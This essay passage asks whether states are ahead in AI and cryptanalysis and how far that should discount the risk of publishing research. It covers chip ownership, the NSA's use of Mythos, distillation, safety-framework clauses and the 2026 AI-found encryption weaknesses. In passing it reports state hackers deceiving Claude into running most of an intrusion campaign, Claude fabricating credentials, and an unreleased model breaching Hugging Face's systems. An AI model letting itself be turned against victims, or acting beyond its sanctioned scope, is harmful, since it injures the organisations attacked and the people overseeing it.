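These rates come from a time when people did most of the searching with much weaker tools. By 2026 AI models could find weaknesses that experts had missed. In July of that year, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a shortened version of the cipher AES, both of which experts had studied for years. Neither attack affected any system in use. Each cost about $100,000, and the work on HAWK took 60 hours, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*.

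These results show that searching has become easier, but not how often two searchers find the same flaws. Nobody seems to have published an updated count, so an outsider has to estimate the overlap. If two teams each find a random 5% of the flaws in a program, any flaw found by one team has a 5% chance of having been found by the other. If AI lets each team find half the flaws, the chance rises to 50%. Teams that use the same model may overlap even more, because the model is likely to find the same flaws for both.

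AI could also reduce the overlap for a while. If it exposes a huge number of flaws that people could not find before, and each team can examine only a few of them, two teams may seldom choose the same ones. But for popular software, which many people search, the rates from 2017 are probably too low. A higher rate would support a discount for everyone who can run such a search, including some criminals as well as states. The flaws a state keeps secret would also become public sooner, especially if software makers use the same models to find and repair them.

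### What should raise or lower the estimate

A long-standing mission is a good reason to think a particular agency is more likely to be ahead. The NSA, for example, found the flaw in SHA-0 because it kept studying its own design after releasing it. Long experience with codes suggests that an agency may be ahead on a new attack on a cipher, but it is much weaker evidence that the agency is ahead in a field it has only recently entered.

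Secret data can give an agency a lead that outsiders could not match, however talented they are. An agency that has intercepted a country's messages for years can test its ideas on ciphers that outsiders have never seen. Private groups have the same advantage on a smaller scale. For example, outsiders could not have measured how long the exploits RAND studied lasted without the private group's records. The agency does not have this advantage when a result depends only on published data.

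When a search is cheap, an outsider should think it more likely that any actor who can afford it and has a reason to try has already succeeded. A small state can easily afford to find an attack that takes $100,000 to discover, and some criminal groups can afford it too. In software, an actor who has found a flaw can also quickly build a working exploit. The researchers in RAND's data took a median of 22 days to do so once they had an exploitable flaw. But open researchers can run a cheap search too, which shortens any lead.

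An outsider should think a secret programme less likely to be ahead if the work needs commercial scale, at least where companies spend much more than governments. An agency can hire excellent mathematicians without attracting much attention, but it can't easily build a secret copy of an industry with its own factories and suppliers. Spy satellites were an exception for decades because governments were willing to pay for sharp images long before a commercial market existed.

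## Whether states are ahead in AI

Companies own most of the chips that train AI models, so states are unlikely to have the kind of long lead in AI that they had in satellite imaging. But a state can lead in one area of AI and trail in another, and people who say that states are ahead may mean general models such as Claude and ChatGPT, the methods for training them, military and surveillance systems, hacking tools, or data that only governments have.

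### Who owns the computing power

Training a general model takes thousands of specialised chips, and outsiders can estimate who has them from sales figures and public announcements. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes about 500 systems. Companies' share of the total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. In 2019 the most powerful system was Summit, at a US government laboratory in Tennessee. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI and was more than 50 times as powerful.

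The survey covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing power, and public sources would tend to miss a secret government computer. Chip sales provide a check, because even a secret buyer has to get its chips from somewhere. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A secret cluster would have to fit into the other 29%, along with Chinese companies, smaller cloud providers and the known government laboratories. Projects that governments outside the United States promote as "sovereign AI" made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI reports that companies seem to own most of those projects too.

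The remainder is big enough to include a large secret cluster, but the building would be hard to miss. Colossus had about $7 billion worth of hardware and needed as much electricity as 250,000 households. The US government requested $73.4 billion for its national intelligence programme for 2025, so it could have afforded one such machine. But the cost of the leading system has been rising 1.9-fold a year, and at that rate it would reach about $21 billion by the end of 2026. A government could rent chips instead, but then some of the cloud company's staff would have to know about the project.

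A government can train one good model without owning most of the world's chips. The US Department of Energy is planning a system called Solstice with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (*Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*). Epoch AI has estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. If each of Solstice's chips did 10^15 useful operations a second, Solstice could do that many in about two months.

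Getting ahead of the companies would be harder, because it would take better training methods as well as chips. Developers find such methods by running many experiments, which use computing power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that an advantage in chips therefore grows into an advantage in methods. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it is campaigning for tighter controls on chip exports to China, but the argument is plausible and applies to the NSA as well as to Chinese laboratories. A secret team could still have an idea that the companies have missed, but it would have had far fewer chances to test its ideas.

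China's government has the same problem and fewer chips. Pilz and colleagues estimate that China has 15% of AI supercomputer performance and the United States has 75%. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, the main Chinese chipmaker, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Anthropic's head of national security told a Senate committee that President Xi Jinping had instructed senior officials in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" in AI (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). If China had a better secret model, Xi might say this to mislead rivals, but he would also be telling his own officials that they were failing.

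Chinese developers also use chips that are only partly counted in these figures. US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, and some Chinese companies reportedly train models in data centres in Southeast Asia. China's position is therefore better than it looks, though these chips mostly go to companies that release their models or sell access to them.

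### Governments as customers

If the NSA had a better general model than the companies, it would not need to use theirs. In April 2026 it was using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to only about 40 organisations because it was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The Department of Defense, which oversees the NSA, was then arguing in court that using Anthropic's tools threatened national security. By June the NSA was bringing in about six Anthropic engineers to help it use Mythos, according to a *Financial Times* report that Small Wars Journal (2026) summarised.

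Other parts of the military used Claude in war. Newsweek and The Next Web reported that Palantir's targeting system, Maven, was running Claude when it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran.

A government that depends on a supplier for an AI capability can lose it suddenly. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June, after the administration's export order led Anthropic to withdraw it (Defense One, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). Access was uneven across agencies even before that. In April CISA, the agency that helps protect American civilian networks and infrastructure, had no access to Mythos (Axios, *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), although the NSA had access that same week.

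Tests on the US government's own networks are further evidence that it had nothing as good as Anthropic's Mythos model. Senator Mark Warner said in June, citing the director of the NSA, that Mythos had needed only hours to get into nearly every classified system the government has. An official later told the Associated Press that Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them that fast (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Even this milder account suggests that the government had no equally good tool, since it would presumably have used one to find and fix those flaws already.

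### Chinese hackers and military researchers

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few of them. The hackers persuaded the model that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of decisions in each attack. Claude also made things up, including passwords that didn't work. The attackers mostly relied on standard hacking tools that anyone can download. The report included few technical traces that outsiders could use to check the attribution, so this account depends largely on Anthropic's own claims.

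Chinese military researchers have also built on public models. In 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by researchers including members of the army's Academy of Military Science. The team had further trained an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, on about 100,000 military dialogues to make an intelligence assistant called ChatBIT. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce it. The army has since moved to Chinese models. Anthropic writes that the army is buying systems that use DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support hacking.

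### What a borrowed model reveals

A state that adapts a public model is probably not hiding a much better one. Bayes' rule gives a rough measure of this evidence. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the NSA had a better general model than Mythos Preview. She also thinks the agency was four times as likely to use Mythos, despite its own department's objections, if it had nothing better. Learning that the agency did use it should lower her estimate to about 6%.

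The ChatBIT paper deserves less weight. It used a model that was more than a year old and far from the best available, which suggests that the researchers took whatever was convenient. Other Chinese units might have had a better model without telling them. If such a paper is only a third more likely to appear when the army has no better model, a 20% estimate that the army has one should fall only to 16%.

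State hackers have a reason to use public products even if they own better ones, because a defender who catches them sees only a widely used tool and learns nothing about the state's best work. Anthropic can also detect only the hackers who use its models. A group that ran a secret model on its own computers would not appear in the company's records, so a list of caught hackers will always make states look dependent on public models.

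If a state uses a company's general-purpose AI model, that doesn't reveal much about the state's other capabilities. The NSA could need Anthropic's model and still have hacking tools and intercepted messages that Anthropic has never seen.

### Where states probably lead

States are almost certainly ahead in military and surveillance applications. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition with biometric records and intercepted communications. Companies may have written much of the software, but only the state has the police, the legal powers and the records of the whole population. Someone publishing a paper on facial recognition can reasonably assume that China already has a working version of the method. The paper might still help a poorer government that has cameras but few engineers.

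Secret data gives some states an advantage that no company can buy. In 2025 Anthropic and the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons developed a filter to recognise dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. Anthropic was ahead on the model, but its staff could not legally know enough to write the list of warning signs the filter needed, so the agency had to supply it.

States also stockpile software flaws. The NSA used one Windows exploit, EternalBlue, for more than five years before thieves stole it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017 with other NSA tools. The security company Symantec later found that a Chinese group had been using related NSA tools for at least a year before that, so two states already had parts of the collection. A month after publication, somebody used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers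 and demanded payment. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many users had not installed it. An author who discounted the harm of publication because the NSA and a Chinese group already had the tools would have overlooked the attacker behind WannaCry.

AI may be eroding these stockpiles. Anthropic says the makers of the Firefox browser used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than they had fixed in all of 2025. Some of those bugs may have been in a state's collection. Agencies can use the same models to find new flaws, but the software's makers would be searching too, and a flaw the makers find first is worth very little to an agency.

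The US government also gets to see many models early. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In June an executive order asked companies to give agencies access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The NSA defines which models the order covers (Breaking Defense, 2026). The government finished the detailed rules in August but did not publish them (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October whether the rules allowed companies to share models with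 other governments.

This early access does give agencies a secret lead, but a short one. They get a month under the order, whereas IBM and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis for 16 years before it became public. Testers also learn what a model can do, but not how the company trained it. An author can learn nothing from the arrangement about China, Russia or anybody else outside it.

### Theft and copying

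A rival state that wants a company's training methods can try to steal them. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that runs them. They said he was secretly working for two Chinese companies. His case shows that an insider can copy such files over many months, but files about one company's chips are of limited use to anyone without them.

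Distillation copies a model's abilities without breaking in. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories do this to American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information to detect the practice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) reports that Chinese state media called this a sign of American "anxiety" about China's progress.

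The American companies would benefit from restrictions on their Chinese competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suspect the companies of wanting rules that protect their own position. But some of the evidence comes from China. Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" that the country's laboratories depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut.

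A rival can copy much of what a model already on sale does by training on its answers, which is called distillation, without having the weights. This supports discounting the risk of publishing research on such models. It supports almost no discount for a model that only a few dozen vetted organisations can use, because distillation requires a large number of answers. The copier also still needs chips, and distillation doesn't reveal the original training method, so a paper explaining that method would give a Chinese laboratory something it could not get by asking the model questions.

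### How far open-weight models trail

Most attackers can't train a model or pay spies, so how far behind they are is best measured by the gap between the best closed models and those anyone can download. Chinese laboratories often release capable models as open weights. In May 2026 Anthropic cited estimates that the best American models were at least several months ahead of China's best, and called those estimates uncertain. Some of China's best models are closed, so the American lead over downloadable models could be larger. But Kimi K3, which prompted the open-weights letter in July, came close enough to the best American models to suggest a gap of months, not years.

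By then, security specialists already found such models useful. In their June letter against the restrictions on Anthropic's models, security leaders wrote that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Many said they regularly used other companies' models and open-source ones, according to the Associated Press (2026). They meant this as a reason to lift the restrictions, but it could equally alarm people who worry about what criminals can download.

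A gap of months limits the harm from publishing the best closed model's weights, because criminals would otherwise get the same abilities from other developers months later. In the invented example at the start, publication gave criminals the method five years early and added 20 units of harm. If they had got it only six months early, publication would have added 2. An author can justify this reduction with models that anyone can test, without assuming anything about secret programmes.

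The reduction in risk depends on other developers continuing to publish. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models private, which would widen the gap. The gap is also wider when measured from the companies' unreleased models. Attackers can do a lot of damage in a few months if defenders are still repairing the flaws that the new model finds.

### How developers have used the argument

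When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in February 2019, it acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, and said its approach would limit how many did so at first. It released larger versions in May and August, and said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In November it released the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

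OpenAI could talk to the handful of groups able to build the model, so its evidence about them was much better than a guess about an intelligence agency. But those groups were not the spammers and propagandists OpenAI was worried about. The nine-month delay gave outsiders time to study the smaller versions and build detectors, and it did little to hold researchers back.

Current safety frameworks apply the argument to competitors. In the clause described at the start, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when the framework was released. The criticism is understandable, because a company under commercial pressure would decide for itself whether a rival's safeguards were comparable. The clause may not last, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that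 it was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models breached Hugging Face's systems and another approached OpenAI's critical threshold for hacking (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)).

Anthropic's policy has changed more. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, the company said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In version 3.0, from February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

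The 2026 policy also makes the argument harder to use quietly. Anthropic has to report the overall risk as well as the extra risk from its own models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve any decision to go ahead that is based partly on the extra risk being small. A university researcher usually needs nobody's approval to publish a result on the grounds that states surely have it.

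OpenAI's clause is about what a rival releases, which outsiders can check. Anthropic's reason for not pausing is partly about what rivals are training, which outsiders often can't see. This makes it closer to an appeal to secret programmes, although the rivals Anthropic has in mind are known companies whose products people can test.

### Who already has what an author might publish

Other leading AI companies are the most likely to already have an unpublished training method, because they employ people with similar training and run similar experiments. The US government may have the resulting models without knowing the method. Chinese laboratories may have found or stolen it, and if so, China's army would probably get it too, because China has a policy of passing commercial AI to its armed forces. Smaller states and criminals almost certainly lack it. Most of them could not use an expensive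 method, but they would benefit once an open-weight developer used it and released the model. If the method is cheap, such as a way to improve an existing model with a few hundred dollars' worth of computing, criminals could use it themselves without waiting for such a release.

Publishing a model's weights does little harm if the model is no better than those people can already download, because anyone with suitable computers has the capability. If the model is as good as the best closed models, its developer has the capability, some American and British agencies may have access, and Chinese laboratories are probably months behind. Everyone else has to use the model through an account that the developer can close. Publishing the weights would remove that control, even over people who already had accounts.

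A large intelligence agency plausibly has many ways to break into computers, but it may well lack any particular technique. If a technique depends on a model that came out last month, agencies have had little more time to discover it than anybody else. Anyone with an account can cheaply look for ways around a chatbot's safeguards, so criminals and hobbyists may well find those first. A technique that uses secret data, such as intercepted messages from a particular military network, is probably known to one or two states and useless to most others.

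CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, probably know roughly what the leading American models can do before the public does. Once a model is released, any state can test it, and so can a criminal with some skill and patience. Strong attackers may therefore learn little from a published evaluation score, though weaker ones can use it to choose the model that suits them best. If the model is unreleased, only the developer and its testers know the result. Rival laboratories would learn from its publication that the capability is possible, which may persuade them to fund the work. The test questions and the prompts that drew out the dangerous behaviour can save an attacker much more effort than the score, and fewer people are likely to have them.

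## The encryption weaknesses that AI companies reported in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used encryption and reported them to the US government instead of publishing them. Anyone who is sure that states are ahead would expect the NSA to have known about them already. Almost everything about the findings is secret, so outsiders have only a few official statements, press reports based on unnamed sources, and cryptographers' guesses.

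### Private reports and paused research

What we know about the first few months comes from unnamed sources. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told the NSA and CAISI about their progress. He writes that the news "spooked" the NSA and that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause the work, though it is unclear whether all of them did.

Two people told Reuters that all three companies had paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that Google's work nearly stopped in November and that, according to one of the two people, Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The *New York Times* reported that the agency also wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to limit any further work to a small team in close contact with it. Neither company nor the NSA had publicly confirmed this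 by December 4, according to Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The news site The Information reported this on November 30, and int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes the report.

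### The lattice papers

Also on November 30, Anthropic published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Cryptographers designed these standards to resist quantum computers, which could break RSA and elliptic curves if anyone built one large enough. Many people confused the papers with the secret findings, but Anthropic and British officials say the two are unrelated.

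The published attack has no practical use today. Steven Bellovin, the Columbia computer scientist, writes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the attack would need a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe". *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a group of independent cryptographers found it needs far more computing power than older attacks that are already impractical. Anthropic said only that the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the type of lattice these standards use. The company had shown its work to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing it.

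### The official statements of December

On December 2 the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. They said the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, because adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later.

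The NSA also told these operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. It suggested stronger versions of older methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the agency did not call the listed methods broken and had not approved any of them for these networks.

The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He confirmed that it affected algorithms in use but would not name them. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, also named no algorithms in its statement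 that day.

Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and "have always existed". The companies refused to publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the statement confirmed a *Financial Times* report from two days earlier.

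On December 6 Reuters reported, again from unnamed sources, that the NSA was considering rules for such research. They might require government security clearances for sensitive work, limit what commercial users of AI could do, and let the agency see any significant finding first. Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them.

### Guesses about elliptic curves

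In elliptic-curve cryptography, a private key is a secret whole number. To make the public key, the owner takes an agreed point on the curve and adds it to itself that many times, using a special rule for adding points. A computer can do this quickly even for huge numbers, but nobody has published a fast way to work out the private key from the public key. The best published method takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of points on the curve. The curve P-256 has roughly 2^256 points, so this method takes about 2^128 steps, and cryptographers say the curve has 128 bits of security.

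Filippo Valsorda, who reproduced the discovery about the NSA's seeds, took the guidance of December 2 as a sign that 256-bit curves may be broken. But Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too, according to Constantin (2026), in *Prince*. Prince said his company had been briefed, but he may only have been cautious. Bellovin reads the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring.

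According to Soghoian, Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, and warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. An attack that took 2^110 steps instead of 2^128 would break P-256 in their sense, even though nobody could carry it out. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. int08h notes that there is no public paper that could settle the matter.

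### The NSA's change of advice in 2015

If the secret weakness is in elliptic curves, a puzzle from 2015 becomes relevant. The NSA had promoted such curves for two decades. In August of that year it told suppliers who had not yet adopted them to avoid "making a significant expenditure" on doing so, and to wait for post-quantum methods. It also changed its list of approved methods, as Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, describe:

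| Method | Bits of security against published attacks | On the 2005 list | On the 2015 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 | 128 | Yes | No |
| P-384 | 192 | Yes | Yes |
| RSA with 3,072-bit keys | 128 | No | Yes |

The NSA attributed the change to progress in quantum computing, but that can't explain why it dropped P-256 while allowing RSA at the same level of security. Koblitz and Menezes considered whether the agency could break a curve in a number of steps close to the cube root of its number of points. Breaking P-256 would then take about 2^85 steps, and users would need P-384 to get 128 bits of security. In 2013 two academics had published a method that was this fast, but only after preparatory work of about 2^171 steps for a curve the size of P-256. That preparation would take about seven trillion times as long as the ordinary attack. The NSA might have found a way to make do with much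 less preparation, or merely feared that somebody would. It had made an unexplained change to a standard before, when it corrected SHA-0.

There are innocent explanations too. Small improvements in ordinary attacks might threaten P-256 within a few decades, and some government secrets must be kept longer than that. An NSA official told one supplier that the agency had been thinking of departments with small security budgets, which could not afford to change systems twice. Koblitz and Menezes also suspected that the main reasons may have been political rather than technical, because the announcement surprised NIST and even researchers in the NSA's own defensive branch. But those researchers would have been just as surprised if a few colleagues had discovered an attack and kept it secret.

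The agency's reputation had suffered in 2013, when documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed that it had put a back door in Dual EC, a standard way of generating random numbers. According to Reuters, it had also secretly paid the company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. The NSA may then have wanted to stop promoting elliptic curves because people no longer trusted its advice about them.

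The Dual EC back door worked only for someone who knew a secret number, so the NSA could use it without worrying that a Russian or Chinese mathematician would find it. But anyone clever enough could discover a general weakness in elliptic curves. Koblitz and Menezes therefore doubted that the NSA would recommend curves it knew to be weak, since this would expose American government users to foreign attack. This is a good reason to think the agency knew of no serious weakness when it first promoted the curves, but a much weaker reason to rule out a discovery shortly before 2015, since that would have given the agency good cause to change its advice.

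They also found it hard to believe that outsiders could have missed an efficient general attack for so long. If the guesses about 2026 are right, outsiders did miss a weakness for about four decades, until AI models found it. Their argument from Snowden's documents has held up better. Published accounts of the documents gave no evidence that the NSA was ahead on factoring or elliptic curves, although such a secret could have been too closely held to appear in them.

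### Wang's case that the NSA already knew

In December 2026 the blogger Andy Wang argued that the AI companies had rediscovered an attack the NSA had known about by 2015. Wang writes that Menezes now suspects the same (*Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, 2026).

Wang's most interesting evidence is the NSA's advice of December 2. The agency recommended the strongest methods on its 2015 list, including P-384, for systems that couldn't yet move to post-quantum encryption. New attacks tend to improve, so Wang asks how an agency that had just heard of this one could be confident that P-384 would survive. He thinks the NSA had studied the attack for years.

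The NSA may have had more time than Wang assumes. He imagines that the companies told it a few weeks earlier, but VandeHei dates their conversations to the summer. That would have given the NSA's mathematicians several months to work out how quickly the attack becomes harder as keys get longer. The NSA also offered P-384 only as a stopgap, and may have recommended it because it was already on an approved list and operators had nothing better they could install at once.

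Wang also points to the resistance of the NSA and GCHQ to hybrid encryption, which combines an elliptic curve with a post-quantum method so that an attacker has to break both. He argues that if the agencies knew the curves were weak, they would have seen little point in including them. The agencies said that hybrids are less efficient and more complicated to build. Wang finds this implausible because elliptic curves add little overhead, but large organisations often prefer one system to two. He admits that his theory doesn't explain why the agencies couldn't have supported hybrids that used P-384.

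### Evidence that the discovery was new

Whitehouse's statement is the most direct evidence against Wang. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, which has shared secrets about codes with the NSA for decades, so he was better placed than any outsider to know. *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*, which also described the weaknesses as "previously unknown".

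But Whitehouse may have meant that the weakness was new to his agency, or new to anyone who could talk about it. He referred journalists to the NSA when they asked who had made the discovery. If the NSA had kept an attack secret even from its closest ally, he could have honestly believed the weakness was new and been wrong. The newspaper's wording may only reflect what officials or companies told it.

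According to VandeHei, the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected. An agency that had just learned of a threat to its own networks might well do this, but one that had used the attack for years would also be alarmed that others were finding it, because it would lose an advantage and American systems would be in more danger. Like many signs of secret knowledge, the early warning is therefore weak evidence of whether the NSA already knew about the attack.

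The NSA's removal of P-256 in 2015 is still the best evidence that the agency knew, but it has several ordinary explanations. It is also irrelevant if the secret weakness is not in elliptic curves. An outsider could reasonably put the chance that the agency knew between 10% and 50%.

### If the NSA did know

Whether the NSA already has the method matters little to an American company deciding whether to publish it. The company would mainly worry about rival states and criminals, who don't get a method just because the NSA has it.

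As an invented example, suppose rival powers account for 60% of the feared harm, smaller states for 25% and criminals for 15%. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that the rival powers already have the method, and that no smaller state or criminal has it. The discount is then 20% of 60%, or 12%. Proof that the NSA had known of the weakness since 2015 would show that a well-staffed agency could find it without modern AI. That might raise the chance that the rivals have the method to 30%, but the discount would still be only 18%. It would rise much further only if the NSA's knowledge were strong evidence of what China or Russia knew.

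Another argument could reduce the estimate by more. Wang expects a Chinese AI model to find the same result within months or a year. If he is right, publication would give China's government the method at most a year early. This reduction depends on how quickly Chinese laboratories progress, not on whether the NSA already knew of the attack.

Criminals would probably have to wait longer. Whitehouse didn't expect them to be able to exploit the discovery, which he thought would remain "the domain of national security". He may have been thinking of the cost, since the companies told the government that breaking encryption would take a great deal of computing. If that cost falls, any criminal who can pay it could use a published method, but a secret one would first have to leak or be rediscovered.

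The answer matters far more to people the NSA spies on. If the agency has been able to read messages protected by P-256 for eleven years, part of the harm has already happened, and publication might help them stop the rest. American allies and companies would also want to know why the agency had left them exposed for so long.

### Who should control the findings

The case for secrecy starts with intelligence officials' fear that China could steal the companies' work. This fear is a reasonable argument for better security and for keeping fewer copies. But the officials are implicitly assuming that China doesn't yet have the method, whereas people who discount the risk of publishing because "states already have it" assume that it does.

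The companies accepted secrecy about their methods but defended the research. They wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Testing their models before release also gives defenders an early warning. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings and said they were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

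Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is some evidence that a third could do so. The evidence would be stronger if we knew they had found the same weakness, but they didn't say in their statement whether they had. Both also have unusually powerful models and a lot of computing power, and both were testing their models on cryptography. A Chinese laboratory with fewer chips might need much longer, and a small company might not find a weakness at all.

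Critics think the government has hidden too much. Soghoian argues that it should brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and that NIST should speak for it publicly instead of the NSA. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret, and could lose access to further information if they talked. Everyone else has to plan from hints. He fears that frightened organisations will rush to replace their encryption, which costs more than a planned change and can take important systems out of service. People were certainly alarmed, and the price of bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell to a two-year low.

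He also thinks a halt to the companies' research would be unwise and unlikely to work. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that, by December 7, other independent experts and large companies were arguing that controls on research would harm national security.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role in a podcast released on December 6. He called encryption a "special case" because the government has a strong interest in it, and said that officials were right to decide "who sees what when". He has a point, because a company can't judge from its own records what foreign intelligence services know or which military systems are vulnerable. But the NSA also breaks codes, so if it saw a finding first, it could use it against foreign targets while deciding how much to tell the public. Independent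 experts who knew the details could at least challenge that decision.

The NSA's failed efforts in the 1970s to restrain academic cryptographers were a smaller version of this dispute. Reuters says the new rules would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s. Because the NSA would see an AI company's new attack before publication, the rules would also ensure that the United States already had the attack, but the company would learn nothing about whether other governments did.

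### Publishing a warning and publishing a method

A software maker usually needs the details of a flaw to repair it, but users of weak encryption can often manage without them by switching to encryption based on different mathematics. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, so many organisations could act on a warning alone. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic, and that automatic updates would bring it to many more users.

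Publishing the method as well would have helped experts check whether P-384 is a safe stopgap and decide which systems to replace first. It would also have given attackers a head start on any organisation that was slow to replace its encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, and an order President Trump signed in June gives US agencies until 2035. A year's delay before a rival state finds the attack would therefore protect the companies' own systems but leave many government systems exposed.

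Replacing the encryption doesn't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. Keeping the method of attack secret can still help, since many secrets lose their value with age, but the NSA wants to keep some of its information secret for 75 years. Digital signatures are less exposed to this problem because people normally check them soon after they are made. A forger who learned the method after everyone had changed systems would have little use for it.

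Warnings also help attackers. Foreign laboratories now know that AI models can find weaknesses in encryption that people rely on, and many have probably read the guess that 256-bit curves are where to look. Outsiders took years to find out why the NSA had corrected SHA-0, but laboratories with strong AI models may be much quicker.

Officials could have named the affected algorithms and said roughly how many steps an attack takes, while keeping the method secret. Organisations would then have known whether RSA was safe for now and how urgently to replace each system. Attackers would have learned more too, but outsiders were guessing at the algorithms within a day of the warning. If they guessed right, the disclosure would probably have added little risk. If they guessed wrong, official silence has kept attackers looking in the wrong place but has also left defenders confused.

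Anthropic's decisions about the lattice attack and the secret weaknesses depended largely on who could use each method. It published the lattice attack in full, since nobody has a computer that could run it and the papers help experts judge the new standards. It withheld the other methods because they affect encryption that many people have yet to replace. The company did not justify either decision by saying that a government already had the result.
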